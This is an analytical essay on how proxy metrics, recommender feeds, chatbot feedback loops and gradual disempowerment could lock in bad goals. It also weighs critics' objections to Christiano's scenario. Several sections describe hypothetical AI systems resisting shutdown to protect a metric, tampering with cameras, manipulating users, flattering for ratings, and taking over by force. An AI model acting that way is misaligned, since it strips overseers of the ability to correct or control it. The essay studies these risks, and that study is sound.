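A world in which everyone relied on their own finely tuned values would have drawbacks too. Nguyen discusses the hide, an old English unit of land equal to what an average family needed to live on. A hide was therefore larger on poor soil than in a fertile valley, and a king who gave each of his soldiers a hide treated them more equally than if he had given each ten acres. But while anyone with a rope can check ten acres, only local people could judge how much land made a hide, so a local official could have cheated a soldier he disliked by giving him a swamp.

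Shared measures also let outsiders hold people to account. The children's heart surgeons in Bristol presumably had a rich idea of what good surgery was, but it would have helped parents more to have a death rate they could compare with other hospitals'.

Nguyen accepts much of this. He thinks people need precise, common targets to cut carbon emissions or raise vaccination rates, and that these targets are worth the loss of detail. He proposes "value federalism", in which people settle some values together on a large scale and leave others to small communities or individuals. Countries can agree on a number for emissions without agreeing on one for fitness or family life. But even a measure that people design themselves will leave things out. In a slightly fictionalised example from Nguyen's university, staff who wanted to defend the humanities set targets for the number and diversity of teachers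 but left out creativity, because nobody could have tracked it over the years.

The case for shared measures shows that institutions need them, but not that people must adopt them as their own values. A nurse can record a patient's waiting time accurately and still put the patient first, though it is less clear that most people can keep this up for a whole career. Nguyen has heard many people say they started wearing a Fitbit to become healthier or happier, then found years later that they had forgotten about everything except their step count.

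### Do feeds change what people want?

An algorithm that chooses what people see could be rewarded for changing their preferences, whereas a Fitbit counts steps whether or not its wearer cares about them. Stuart Russell claims that algorithms are already changing people in this way, in a passage from *Human Compatible* quoted in zdgroff's 2021 forum post, *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* He argues that the best way to get clicks is to make people's preferences more predictable rather than show them what they already like, and that in politics this tends to mean making people more extreme.

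An algorithm can sometimes get more clicks by changing what a person responds to. Suppose a feed shows a man 100 posts a week. He clicks on 40 of them if they are about gardening and 30 if they are about politics, but ten weeks of political posts would make him angry enough to click on 60 a week from then on. Gardening posts would bring 2,080 clicks in a year. Political posts would bring 300 in the first ten weeks and 2,520 in the other 42, a total of 2,820. An algorithm that maximises clicks over the year will therefore show him politics, even though one that maximises only the next click would show him gardening.

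Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues (2022) found something similar in a simulation, described in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. A system trained to maximise long-term engagement pushed its simulated users' preferences towards the same point. A system that looked only one step ahead did this less strongly. The users' preferences changed according to rules taken from earlier research, so the simulation shows what could happen if real people's preferences change in the same way. The researchers acknowledge that nobody had yet measured how much this happens in practice.

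Zdgroff doubted that this was happening at all, because changing people is hard and an algorithm would probably gain far more from showing them things they already like. Another forum user offered a simpler explanation. Extreme posts get clicks today, so the algorithm shows them, and people who see many of them may become more extreme. The change in people would then be a side effect, not a reason the algorithm favours those posts. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reports a controlled experiment that fits this explanation, since ranking items by popularity requires no plan to change anyone. A company that tried to fix its feed by making the algorithm look only one step ahead would weaken the incentive Russell describes, but the extreme posts would still get clicks.

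Experiments show that feeds can change political attitudes. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid American users of X to use either its algorithmic feed or a chronological one, chosen at random, for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. The study was completed by 4,965 people. Among those who had previously used the chronological feed, people who switched to the algorithm became 0.12 standard deviations more conservative about policy and current events. For example, 25% of them thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who didn't switch. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who were already using it.

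Gauthier and colleagues think this is partly because the algorithm leads people to follow conservative activists, whom they keep following after they switch it off. If so, the experiments on Facebook and Instagram may have found no effect because they removed the algorithm from people it had already influenced, so their results don't prove that feeds are harmless. But only 1,206 participants had started on the chronological feed, and they may not be typical users because it isn't X's default.

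These results don't confirm Russell's claim. The algorithm had no significant effect on hostility between the parties or on which party people supported, and views moved in one direction rather than towards both extremes. The algorithm also promoted conservative posts, so people may have been persuaded by what they read. Some would say this changed people's information rather than their preferences, but the two are hard to tell apart. A man who comes to oppose aid to Ukraine after reading 200 posts about it may have come to believe new claims, true or false, or may now care less about Ukrainians.

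*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) describes a ten-day experiment with 1,256 users of X during the 2024 presidential campaign. Moving hostile partisan posts up or down users' feeds shifted their feelings about the other party by two points on a 100-point scale. Quattrociocchi (2025), a computer scientist who commented on the study, considers this roughly equal to three years of natural change. Ten days is too short to show whether the effect would build up over the years or wear off. Because the researchers decided which posts to move, the experiment also doesn't show why a company's algorithm picks the posts it does.

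Russell's claim could be tested directly by giving a randomly chosen group of people a feed for a year, then showing them and a comparison group the same posts to see whose clicks were easier to predict. Zdgroff suggested an experiment along these lines. To find out what drives the algorithm, the other forum user proposed letting it choose between a post that people are likely to click on and a post that they are less likely to click on but that makes them more polarised. If it kept choosing the second, that would be evidence against the simpler explanation.

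### People and models that learn from each other

Chatbots might narrow people's views even without any reward for doing so, because they learn from the people they inform. Suppose a woman suspects that a certain diet cures migraines and mentions it to a chatbot. The developers train the next version on conversations like hers, and it tells her that the diet may well work. She becomes more certain because she takes this for an independent opinion, although it is partly her own. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes that such loops will eventually lead whole populations to settle on false beliefs, which new evidence can then hardly change.

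In their mathematical model, an AI and N − 1 people try to estimate an unknown number. In each round, every person gets a new, slightly inaccurate measurement and combines it with the AI's latest estimate, while the AI combines the estimates of all the people. The AI trusts each person to a degree λ₁, and each person trusts the AI to a degree λ₂, where 1 means treating the other's stated confidence as fully justified. Everyone eventually reaches the right answer if

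(N − 1) · λ₁ · λ₂ ≤ 1

and nobody does if the product is greater than 1. With 100 people and both kinds of trust at 0.05, the product is 0.25, and the new measurements win in the end. With both at 0.2, the product is 4. Then the confidence that people get back from the AI grows faster than their evidence, so chance errors in the first few measurements outweigh everything they learn later.

The theorem is less alarming than it sounds, because it shows only that the group will not settle on exactly the right number, not how far off it will be. A group that settles on 10.01 when the answer is 10 counts as locked in to a false belief. The model also assumes that people never realise the AI is repeating their own views. Qiu and colleagues note that people usually trust each voice less as a group gets larger, and that fact-checking and knowledge that models gain independently of people counteract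 the loop.

They also simulated the loop with 100 copies of a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, which played people with opinions on four controversial subjects, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. Another copy played an expert who read all their opinions and sent back a summary. After 200 rounds, opinions on every subject had bunched together near one end of the scale. But the instructions specified how much the simulated people should trust the expert, and they received no new evidence. The same model also played every part, so the bunching may reflect its own habits.

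The evidence from real users comes from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT through another website over about a year. Qiu and colleagues measured how varied the ideas in people's messages were, focusing on morality, politics and religion, and checked whether the trend changed suddenly when a new version of the model was introduced. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three version changes they could study. Most other influences on what people write would change gradually, so these sudden turns are some evidence that the model played a part.

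Other results are less clear. Over the whole period, variety on these subjects fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. When Qiu and colleagues followed the most active 1% of users individually, variety declined after updates on all six measures, but only two declines were statistically significant, and the decline on the main measure was not. The data also show what people write about, not what they believe. If a new version were better at homework and thousands of students brought it the same essay question on capital punishment, variety would fall even if nobody changed their mind. Following individual users helps to rule this out, but those results are the weakest. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred.

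Laboratory experiments have found that AI can shift the opinions of people who write with it and make a group's opinions less varied. However, much of this research used artificial tasks, such as sorting images into two categories, and looked only at how models influence people. Nobody has yet tested the full feedback loop with real people, which would mean training a model on their views, letting them use it for months and then training it again.

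### When new values are worse

Even if AI changes what people value, the new values could be better than the old ones. Many people in 1800 would have been horrified by modern views on religion or the rights of women, so a move away from today's values wouldn't show that anything had gone wrong. Loss of variety isn't a reliable sign either, because opinions also become less varied when everybody in a society comes to reject slavery. Asking people whether they are content may not help because, as Nguyen points out, someone captured by a metric can be energetic, wholehearted and devoted to it.

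Carroll and colleagues suggest comparing the change in people's tastes with what would have happened without the system, because tastes change anyway. They approximate this natural course with a feed that picks items at random, and treat large departures from it as a reason to investigate. In their simulation, the system trained for long-term engagement did 35% worse by this standard than the one that looked only one step ahead. A feed that introduced a lonely teenager to chess would also depart from the natural course, and Carroll and colleagues accept that their method will penalise some harmless systems.

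It seems more promising to ask how a change came about and whether people can still reverse it. The friend who introduced Nguyen to jazz changed what he valued, but he then found out for himself what moved him in the music. She would have been disappointed if he had ended up with exactly her taste. We can ask an applicant who chose a law school by rank whether she would still endorse that choice after learning how the ranking formula works and spending a day at the school she turned down. If she would, it is hard to say that the ranking misled her.

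This standard doesn't assume that today's values are right. Whatever the right values are, people who can't question their own will keep any mistakes in them. One weakness is that a thoroughly captured applicant may judge the day's visit by the school's rank. The standard is also too demanding if applied strictly, since nobody chooses the values of her childhood after inspecting the alternatives. It is more useful for comparing two ways of changing people's minds. A chatbot that argues openly for a policy and gives the best objections to it leaves people better able to reconsider than a feed that hides the objections, even if both bring them to the same opinion.

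## How pursuit of the wrong goals could become permanent

People who know what is wrong with a measure may still fail to replace it, and that failure can last for decades without being permanent. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), surviving humans are permanently disempowered only if they lose meaningful influence and never regain a realistic way of restoring it. By comparison, a man locked out of his house has lost access to it but can regain it by calling a locksmith.

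Suppose a country's police have a bad target, and reformers have a 5% chance of replacing it each year. The target will last 20 years on average, but it has only a 0.6% chance of surviving a century. Now suppose the chance of replacing it starts at 5% and halves every year, because each delay makes the next attempt harder. There is then a 90% chance that nobody ever replaces it. So an obstacle that keeps repair unlikely only delays it, though perhaps for a very long time. For a bad target to become permanent, the obstacle has to keep growing or be insurmountable from the start.

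### Five obstacles to repair

Clarke's five mechanisms for lock-in operate in the world Christiano described, where AI runs most of the economy but can pursue only goals that are easy to measure.

Short-term incentives can stop people from fixing a measure they know is bad. Clarke's example is American police departments that use crime-prediction algorithms biased against people of colour. A chief who wanted to correct the bias would need more staff to think it through. With a limited budget, reported crime in his area would probably rise, and his career would suffer. Rohin Shah questioned the example, because people who thought it over might not prefer more crime, higher costs and human bias. Clarke accepted this, but added that using such an algorithm today may set a precedent for using more powerful ones later.

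Incentives like the chief's delay change rather than prevent it permanently. A law that applied to every department would remove most of his disadvantage at once. Rival governments have nobody above them to pass such a law, so they may take much longer to agree, but agreement doesn't automatically get harder each year.

Regulatory capture occurs when a company that benefits from a bad measure influences the officials who could forbid it. Clarke notes that Facebook spent $17 million lobbying the American government in 2019, while regulators were trying to bring in new rules. A company that earns more from a bad measure each year can also spend more on defending it. But other companies may want the opposite law, and politicians need votes as well as donations, so capture on its own has usually only delayed regulation.

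A bad measure can also survive because it is unclear whether anything is wrong. A minister can show that complaints against the police have fallen by 30%, while her critics may have only a feeling that something is wrong. The better AI gets at improving the official figures, the harder it becomes to argue against them. Clarke adds that AI could spread misinformation, which could prevent collective action without convincing anyone, just by distracting the people trying to work out what is wrong. Still, this obstacle lasts only until someone collects an independent measure, such as a survey of crime victims.

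Clarke illustrates dependency with electricity. If research showed that using electricity would eventually make the future worse, people would try to modify the grid and look for flaws in the research, but they probably wouldn't switch the grid off. Dependency gets worse when people lose skills. If AI systems did most of the work of doctors and lawyers, universities would save money by closing most medical and law schools, and soon few people could take over that work.

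Clarke is inconsistent about how long this would last. His summary lists dependency among the mechanisms that could make lock-in permanent, but he later groups it with those that make repair slow and costly. The second view seems right if dependency is the only obstacle. If every human surgeon had retired, training new ones could take 15 years and patients could die in the meantime, but people could still relearn surgery, since they first developed it without teachers. They could also change what AI pursues without giving it up, just as a city can replace its power stations one by one without a blackout.

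Opposition from the AI systems themselves is different because it could grow in response to attempts to fix the problem. A system rewarded for keeping complaints low would score worse if someone switched it off and complaints rose, so it has an incentive to prevent the shutdown. How it would do so depends on what it can plan. Clarke imagines a police system whose only goal is to minimize the number of complaints by the end of the day. It might offer better protection to people who don't complain, but it would have no reason to spend years changing public opinion. A more general system could divide its opponents, undermine their leaders and cut funding for research into better AI.

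Opposition is the clearest way that repair could become impossible, but it also has the least historical evidence, and expecting it comes close to assuming that AI will seek power. Shah thought dependency and opposition were the main reasons to expect lock-in, and that the other three mechanisms were less important. The two would be more dangerous together, because a system that can resist replacement might also stop people from relearning the skills they need to replace it.

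Clarke is unsure whether rapid change would help. People may ignore damage that appears slowly, but they may also notice rapid damage too late. He leans towards thinking faster change is worse, because institutions move slowly even after they recognise a problem. He suggests describing the likely early signs in advance, so that people don't have to interpret them during the crisis.

### Climate change, farming and New Zealand

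Clarke finds his mechanisms at work in three historical cases and takes them as cautious evidence that lock-in is plausible. None is a case of Goodhart's law, because nobody set a target for farming or colonisation. They can show only how a harmful course persists once people are on it.

Companies that burned fossil fuels made money while everyone shared the damage from climate change. Five oil companies have spent €251 million since 2010 on lobbying the European Union, and scientists did not reach a consensus about human-caused warming until the 1990s. But as Clarke points out, physics makes the damage permanent. The political obstacles have proved weaker. Britain, the first country to build an industrial economy on coal, closed its last coal-fired power station in 2024. This came decades too late to prevent warming, but it shows that a country can end even a deep dependency once it has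 alternatives.

Farming lasted much longer. According to Clarke, it arguably made life worse for thousands of years, through epidemics, heavier labour and a poorer diet. Farming communities could feed more people, so they outnumbered and displaced hunter-gatherers. After some generations, the farmers had too many people to feed by hunting, and they had probably lost some of the skills.

Clarke acknowledges that the evidence about health is disputed. Early farmers' skeletons often show more signs of disease, but illness takes time to mark bones, so someone who dies within a week leaves a healthy-looking skeleton. The extra marks may therefore partly mean that more people survived being ill. It was also possible to abandon farming. The Cheyenne grew maize in settled villages before they took up hunting bison on horseback on the Great Plains. But they were few and had plenty of land, so their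 example is weak evidence that a crowded society could do the same.

Farming is the best of the three precedents for a practically irreversible change. It is a weaker precedent for a permanent loss, because it also made cities, writing and modern medicine possible, and few people today would want to undo it.

Clarke considers the colonisation of New Zealand a fairly close analogy to Christiano's scenario. In 1769 the Māori were the only people there. Trade with the British made them better off at first, and tribes that obtained guns devastated those that didn't. Around 540 chiefs signed the Māori text of the Treaty of Waitangi. But the British kept buying land cheaply, including over 30% of the country in 1848 for about 225,000 New Zealand dollars in today's money. As their power grew, they began breaking agreements, confiscating land and waging war. By 1872 the British had a large influence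 on the country's future.

The history fits the later stages of Clarke's account better than the earlier ones. He attributes part of the outcome to ambiguity about whether British influence was good for the Māori. But the English text of the treaty gave the Crown full sovereignty, while the Māori text gave it a lesser right to govern and guaranteed the chiefs' authority over their lands. Many chiefs therefore did not agree to what the British later claimed. European diseases and mass settlement also weakened the Māori, neither of which is among the five mechanisms. The British also had their own plans, so they resemble power-seeking AI more than a system that only tries to reduce complaints.

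The loss was later partly reversed. In 1998 the government apologised to Ngāi Tahu, the tribe whose land it had bought in 1848, and agreed a settlement worth 170 million New Zealand dollars. This was a small part of what the tribe had lost, and it came 150 years late. The settlement was possible partly because the Māori had survived as a people who could vote, sue and protest.

### Bad practices that people gave up

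Clarke chose cases in which his mechanisms had operated, so the cases can't show how often such mechanisms fail. He asks for historical examples of failure, and there are several.

In the 1980s, manufacturers around the world used CFCs, gases that damage the ozone layer, in refrigerators and spray cans. A company that stopped on its own would have borne the cost while its rivals carried on. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase them out, and did. This was easier because few companies made the gases and substitutes soon became available. Leaded petrol was harder to remove. Manufacturers defended it for decades, and drivers all over the world depended on it, but in 2021 the last country stopped selling it for cars, about a century after it was introduced.

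Two more examples come from *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, who had earlier doubted that Christiano's in-between world could last. Japan almost completely suppressed guns while it was isolated, then rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853. People can evidently give up even a very useful technology, but only as long as no rival makes them take it up again. According to research by Bryan Caplan that the paper cites, Soviet party members lost faith in their system partly because people elsewhere were obviously richer and happier.

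The Soviet example suggests that variety between countries helps people notice and correct mistakes. If every country used the same bad measure, no visitor could come home and report that life was better without it. It is encouraging that incentives, lobbying and dependency delayed repair in these examples but didn't prevent it. We can learn much less about AI from them, because petrol couldn't resist being replaced, and every government involved still needed its people to work, fight and pay taxes.

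### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, states and cultures work for people partly because people deliberately steer them, by voting, boycotting and choosing what to buy, but mostly because these institutions need people's labour and cooperation. A government that ruins its citizens' lives therefore weakens itself. If AI replaced their labour, a government could neglect its citizens with much less harm to itself, even if no AI system sought power.

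Suppose a government gets £80 of every £100 in revenue from taxes on people's work. A general strike that stops half of that work costs it £40. If AI companies later provide £80 and workers only £20, the same strike costs £10. Soldiers and police officers can also refuse an order to fire on a crowd, whereas AI systems under the government's control might obey it. Citizens could still vote, but they would have fewer ways to make a government respect the result.

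This could also make familiar measures misleading even if nobody games them. GDP has been a tolerable proxy for prosperity partly because people do most of the work and buy most of the products. In the United States, consumers account for around 70% of spending, and pay for labour has stayed near 60% of GDP for over a century. In Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, GDP could grow at a record rate because AI-run companies were building computers for one another, while people had less and less influence over what the economy produced.

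In the milder version, people remain wealthy, perhaps wealthier than today, but make few of the important decisions. In the extreme version, AI businesses outbid people for land and energy until some people can't afford necessities.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on one institution to keep another in check often just moves the problem. If a government taxes AI profits and pays everybody an income, nobody has to go hungry, but people then depend on the government for their living while it no longer depends on them. Companies can also use their growing profits to influence politicians and public opinion. As people lose influence, they would also lose the ability to fix the problem, so this is a possible route to lock-in, as in the example of the reformers whose chance of success halves each year.

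The main historical evidence comes from "rentier states", which are funded largely by income such as oil revenue rather than taxes and tend to be less answerable to their citizens. This evidence is useful, but it doesn't show that a democracy would collapse if it stopped needing its citizens' taxes. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and has stayed one. Norwegians also still run the country's ministries, police and army, so we can't test the full argument on any existing state.

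Much of the published criticism concerns who would lose power. *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on an AI alignment forum, accepts that people might stop earning wages but points out that they would still own the companies. All income would go to human owners if AI did all the work and earned nothing, and governments could tax any money that AI systems did earn. Rich people would remain the main buyers of films, news and AI companions, so they would still influence culture. The likely result would then be extreme inequality between people rather than the disempowerment of everyone.

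The notes also question why the few dozen people in charge of leading states and AI companies would compete so hard that they lost control themselves, especially if truthful AI warned them. Kulveit and colleagues are vague about this step. The author of the notes guesses that the disempowerment of everyone despite well-aligned AI is a tenth as likely as an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. Whether AI or a few powerful people hold control may make little difference to someone who owns no shares, since either could ignore them. It matters more for permanence, because members of a small ruling group can quarrel, die or change their minds.

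Another objection is that people could deal with gradual harm as it appears, when they would understand it better and have more capable AI to help. This is persuasive for harms that people can see and still have the power to correct, but less so if prosperity keeps them from noticing their loss of influence until it is very hard to reverse.

*How to Count AIs*, a law paper from 2026, argues that the remedies for this kind of disempowerment are political, because humans will keep the power to vote and to regulate AI. That may be true for quite a long time, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that formal rights could lose their force. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) makes the broader criticism that gradual scenarios include the feedback that makes things worse but leave out the feedback that would slow the decline, and so show society sliding towards catastrophe without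 meaningful opposition. People who expect to lose their jobs may organise long before they lose them. That is a good reason to doubt a smooth decline, though organised opposition can also fail, or put somebody worse in charge.

### Measuring dependence on AI

The best measurements so far concern how individuals use chatbots. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for ones that could leave users with false beliefs, or lead them to make value judgements or take actions that did not reflect their own values. Two of the researchers work at Anthropic, and the other two co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

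Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 of the conversations examined, or under 1,500 in total. Some people repeatedly asked Claude what to write to a romantic partner, and it gave them the exact words, the emojis and instructions such as waiting three or four hours before sending. Some users later regretted sending such messages, and one said "it wasn't me".

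The share of moderate or severe cases appeared to rise between late 2024 and late 2025, but only in conversations that users rated. The people giving ratings may have changed over that period, so the rise may not reflect a change in how people use Claude. Users also gave moderate or severe cases a thumbs-up more often than average. A company that trains its chatbot on such ratings could therefore encourage dependence without meaning to, as OpenAI did with flattery.

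These results fall far short of showing permanent disempowerment. In most cases the researchers could see only a risk of harm, not what the user went on to think or do. A man who lets Claude write his love letters can stop, and the study did not test whether he would then write worse ones than before. Measuring a loss of skill would require testing people without AI, letting some of them use it for a year, then taking it away and testing everyone again. To find out whether the loss lasts, researchers would also have to measure how quickly people recovered with practice.

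People can lose some skills without losing control. Sharma and colleagues point out that somebody who uses satellite navigation and can no longer steer by the stars still has just as much power over where they go. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) similarly argues that not everyone needs to be able to do an AI system's work unaided. But it warns that AI may shift power from people who only receive its results to those who write its instructions and approve exceptions. Patients don't need to know how to read a scan, but somebody outside the company that sells the scanning software should be able to tell when the software is wrong.

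Institutions may let that ability disappear because keeping it costs money now and helps only when something fails. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) argues that incentives favour the immediate savings from replacing workers over long-term resilience. For example, at the software company whose developers doubled their output, people ended up reviewing a smaller share of the changes. This shows that they got less practice at reviewing, though not that anyone has forgotten how. Hospitals made a similar mistake without AI when junior doctors lost chances to practise stitching under the four-hour target.

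### Making a goal last for a million years

*Gradual Disempowerment* describes people losing control without anyone planning it, but people could also deliberately use AI to make a goal permanent. Finnveden and colleagues argue that this would become feasible with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. To do this, an institution would have to store its goal accurately, keep its staff loyal to that goal, and prevent outsiders from overthrowing the institution.

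Writing preserves goals poorly, because nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think about a new technology. An institution with AGI could instead store an AI system that had discussed thousands of hypothetical cases with the founders, and consult it whenever a new case came up. If engineers learned to emulate human brains, the institution could also store a founder's mind.

Copying can protect such a record from decay. Suppose any given digit in a copy has a 1% chance of becoming wrong during a year. If a computer compares three copies each year and keeps the majority's version of each digit, the chance of an error in that digit falls to about one in 3,400. With five copies, it is about one in 100,000. The computer then corrects all the copies so that errors don't build up. This works only if the errors are independent, so the institution would have to keep the copies far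 apart so that one meteor strike couldn't destroy them all.

Keeping the institution's AI staff loyal is harder, because AI systems that learn from experience might gradually change their values, as people do. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that before an important decision, the institution could start fresh copies of the original system, brief each one differently, and let them debate and vote. It could also keep resetting the systems that do routine work. The institution could forbid any line of thought that might still change their values, and in the extreme case halt philosophy and technological progress.

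States have fallen because of invasions, rebellions, new technologies and the deaths of their leaders. Death may matter less than one would think, since an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggests that dictators would hold power for only four more years on average if nobody aged. The institution in *AGI and Lock-in* would deal with the other threats by being overwhelmingly powerful. Finnveden and colleagues assume that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set it up and let it defend itself. The institution could then watch everybody closely enough to stop them from building dangerous weapons or a rival institution.

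They think such an institution could last for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They are most confident about millions of years on Earth, because a society could last that long by stagnating. The storage argument is solid, but the claim about loyalty is less certain, since they admit they can't rule out every source of drift. They also assume that developers have learned to give AI whatever goals they intend, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably.

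In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson objects to a similar argument in William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. He points out that something can live forever without keeping its values. Firms, cities and nations can outlive all their members, yet their values often change greatly. Software doesn't age, but it still stops working well as the systems around it change. Hanson also doubts that a single power will take over the world.

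His examples are good evidence that institutions aren't stable by default, but weaker evidence that one designed to prevent change would be unstable, because firms and cities have rivals and keep replacing their staff with people who have their own ideas. Finnveden and colleagues' remedies address both problems in theory, but nobody has tried them for even ten years. Hanson's doubts about a takeover matter more, since without overwhelming power the institution couldn't safely stagnate while its rivals improved.

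*AGI and Lock-in* is mostly about what would be possible, not what is likely. It does suggest that stability could come in stages, since a government might first try to secure itself for a few decades and later extend that protection to centuries. It also argues that if society had the same chance of entering a very stable state every year, it would eventually enter one. At 0.1% a year, the chance that this would happen within 1,000 years is 63%. But the same arithmetic applies to good stable states, such as a permanent ban on slavery.

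This route to permanence also fits poorly with Christiano's scenario, in which AI can pursue only what is easy to measure. If people's AI could faithfully preserve a subtle goal, they would not need to make it pursue low complaint figures. They could still preserve a bad measure if they had come to value it for itself, as a government might if it sincerely believed that a higher GDP always meant a better life.

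To reduce that risk, the founders could make their institution resist any change that voters haven't approved. Hanson is wary of solutions that rely on a strong central authority, because a body powerful enough to stop others from locking in the world's values could end up locking them in itself.

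## Whether this could be an existential catastrophe

Even if the future Christiano described became permanent, whether it was an existential catastrophe would depend on how good life in it was and how much better things could have been.

### Four possible futures

The worst of the four worlds Clarke considers, in which people slowly die out, is an existential catastrophe by definition. In another, medicine has ended disease and ageing, but people have no real freedom or understanding of the world and spend their lives in addictive but unrewarding virtual realities. That would also be a catastrophe on most views, though not on the view that only health and long life matter. People disagree much more about whether the two milder worlds are catastrophes. In one, humanity can use only 1% of the resources it might have had, most of which are far out in space. In the other, people kept correcting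 the proxies but still don't use all the resources within reach.

Suppose humanity could one day use a billion billion times as many resources as it does now. If twice as many happy people are twice as good, a humanity limited to 1% of those resources has lost 99% of its potential. That is almost as bad as extinction, even if everybody alive is content. But perhaps humanity would use its first resources on the most valuable things, and each tenfold increase would add the same amount of value. A billion billion is 18 tenfold increases, and 1% of those resources allows 16 of them, so humanity would lose only about 11% of its potential. Somebody who cares only that the people who exist have good lives may see no loss.

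The same disagreement applies to the world with corrected proxies, which might waste a little or nearly all of what is available. A person can therefore accept every step of Christiano's story and still deny that it ends in catastrophe.

It also matters who uses the other 99%. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) cites two definitions of existential risk. Toby Ord's concerns humanity's potential, while Nick Bostrom's concerns all intelligent life that originates on Earth. If AI systems used the remaining resources and had lives worth living, much less would be lost under Bostrom's definition. Eli Tyre, commenting on Christiano's post, thought it mattered a great deal whether those systems suffered or enjoyed themselves.

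### How long a mild outcome would last

Clarke doesn't see why the 1% world should be the most likely. Donald Hobson, commenting under Clarke's post, doubted that people would keep even 1%. He argued that there is no sharp line between cutting crime through better schools and doing so by rewiring people's brains so that they always obey the law. He thought a powerful enough system would pursue its goal to the extreme, because for most simple goals, the highest-scoring world looks nothing like ours. He allowed that people might be around for decades before that happened.

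Hobson had been much calmer in 2019, when he wrote about weaker systems that learn by trial and error. In his example, a system that controls a city's traffic lights and has to minimise jams might send drivers round in circles, because moving cars don't count as a jam. But people would notice, complain and change it, and the system would have to cause several scandals before it found a trick that nobody could see. Hobson expected such systems to be about as well aligned with people's interests as modern capitalism. His two comments are compatible, because the earlier one assumes that nobody has yet built a superintelligence.

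Christiano's view is more pessimistic than the pleasant 1% world suggests. Carl Shulman complained that the 2019 post misled readers into thinking that AI would never take control by force. Christiano replied that he didn't expect killer robots to be an early problem in the first half of his story. Developers could train AI to act in ways that lead to videos people rate as acceptable, and nobody would approve a video of a robot killing someone. The deeper problems would be too complicated for people to see in the videos.

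Shulman answered that such a system could tamper with the camera, a danger Christiano had written about. Christiano thought a weaker AI would usually spot the early steps, so this protection would fail only late. But he agreed that a robot takeover would follow, perhaps within about a year, because he expected technology to be advancing extremely fast by then. He had focused on the earlier period because it was people's last chance to change course. If he is right, the comfortable world in which people have lost control would be brief, and we can learn little from its comforts about how bad the outcome would be.

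Shulman doubted there would be much of a middle stage, since people would either use fairly well-aligned AI to repair the damage or lose nearly everything. SoerenMind, another commenter, agreed that the world would end up at one extreme or the other but was less sure about the quick repair, because a partly aligned system asked to solve alignment may aim at the wrong thing. People would be safe if they could check its solutions, but if that were easy, supervising AI would have been fairly easy anyway.

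Chen and colleagues successfully used agents to correct faults in small models, which is some evidence for Shulman's side. But people already knew how to measure those faults, and Christiano's scenario is about faults they can't measure.

Shulman also described an exception to his rule. AI systems might take over the United States and China while Japan's AI systems stayed under human control, and the AI-run and human-run states could then coexist indefinitely. This outcome would be close to the 1% world because humanity would keep only part of its future, though some people would still govern themselves.

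### Does the scenario need power-seeking AI?

A forum commenter called Mau raised the main objection to treating the scenario as a separate danger. Mau argues that depending on AI isn't a lasting problem as long as people can find and fix its faults. Banning social media would be very hard, for example, but YouTube was able to change the goal of its recommendation system. For the problem to last, something would have to stop people from making such repairs, and Mau thinks the only plausible candidate is AI that seeks power. In that case, "You get what you measure" describes one form of the danger from power-seeking AI.

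Mau asked whether each of Clarke's five mechanisms could plausibly cause an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI, and whether it could do so without power-seeking.

Short-term incentives fail the test because Mau sees no reason they would be a much greater obstacle in several hundred years than they are now.

Mau gives the same reason for dismissing uncertainty about whether anything is wrong, but the argument is weaker here. Clarke expects AI systems to become better at manipulating what people see and value, so this uncertainty could grow every year. Whether that counts as power-seeking depends partly on the definition. A chatbot might learn from users' ratings to tell them that all is well, with each version more convincing than the last. It would have no plan to gain influence, but its users would become less able to notice that they should change it.

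Regulatory capture would allow the companies that control AI to act on bad values forever. Mau replies that the companies would then be at fault, so making AI do what its developers intend would not help. That is a good reason to leave the case off a list of problems for alignment researchers, but it would still be a catastrophe, because everybody else would have lost their future no matter who was at fault.

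Dependency on its own only delays repair, and AI systems that fight to keep their influence are already seeking power.

Mau's objection therefore succeeds against most of Clarke's list, but it doesn't rule out other mechanisms. Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, in which governments no longer need their citizens' labour, wouldn't require any AI to seek power, but a bad measure wouldn't have to cause it either.

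Christiano largely agreed with Mau that the catastrophic versions of his scenario are a kind of misaligned power-seeking, which he called "the main way the problem is locked in". He thought that, to a lesser extent, reliance on easy measures might keep people from using AI on problems where results take a long time to appear, such as improving government. He considered this a missed opportunity, like the failures of the education system, rather than an existential risk in itself.

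This is a large concession from the person who wrote the scenario. It means that evidence of bad targets in hospitals, or even of chatbots that flatter, has little bearing on the risk of existential catastrophe unless AI systems would also resist correction.

Vanessa Kosoy, commenting under Clarke's post, argued that companies and armies might build AI that can plan far ahead in the real world because they would gain a great deal from it. In her view, each would benefit from its own system in the short term, but together the systems would eventually destroy everything people value. If she is right, a world of narrow systems built only to improve today's complaint figures won't last. But a general also has a strong reason to reject a system that might stop taking orders, so not every incentive favors building such systems.

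### Small harms that add up

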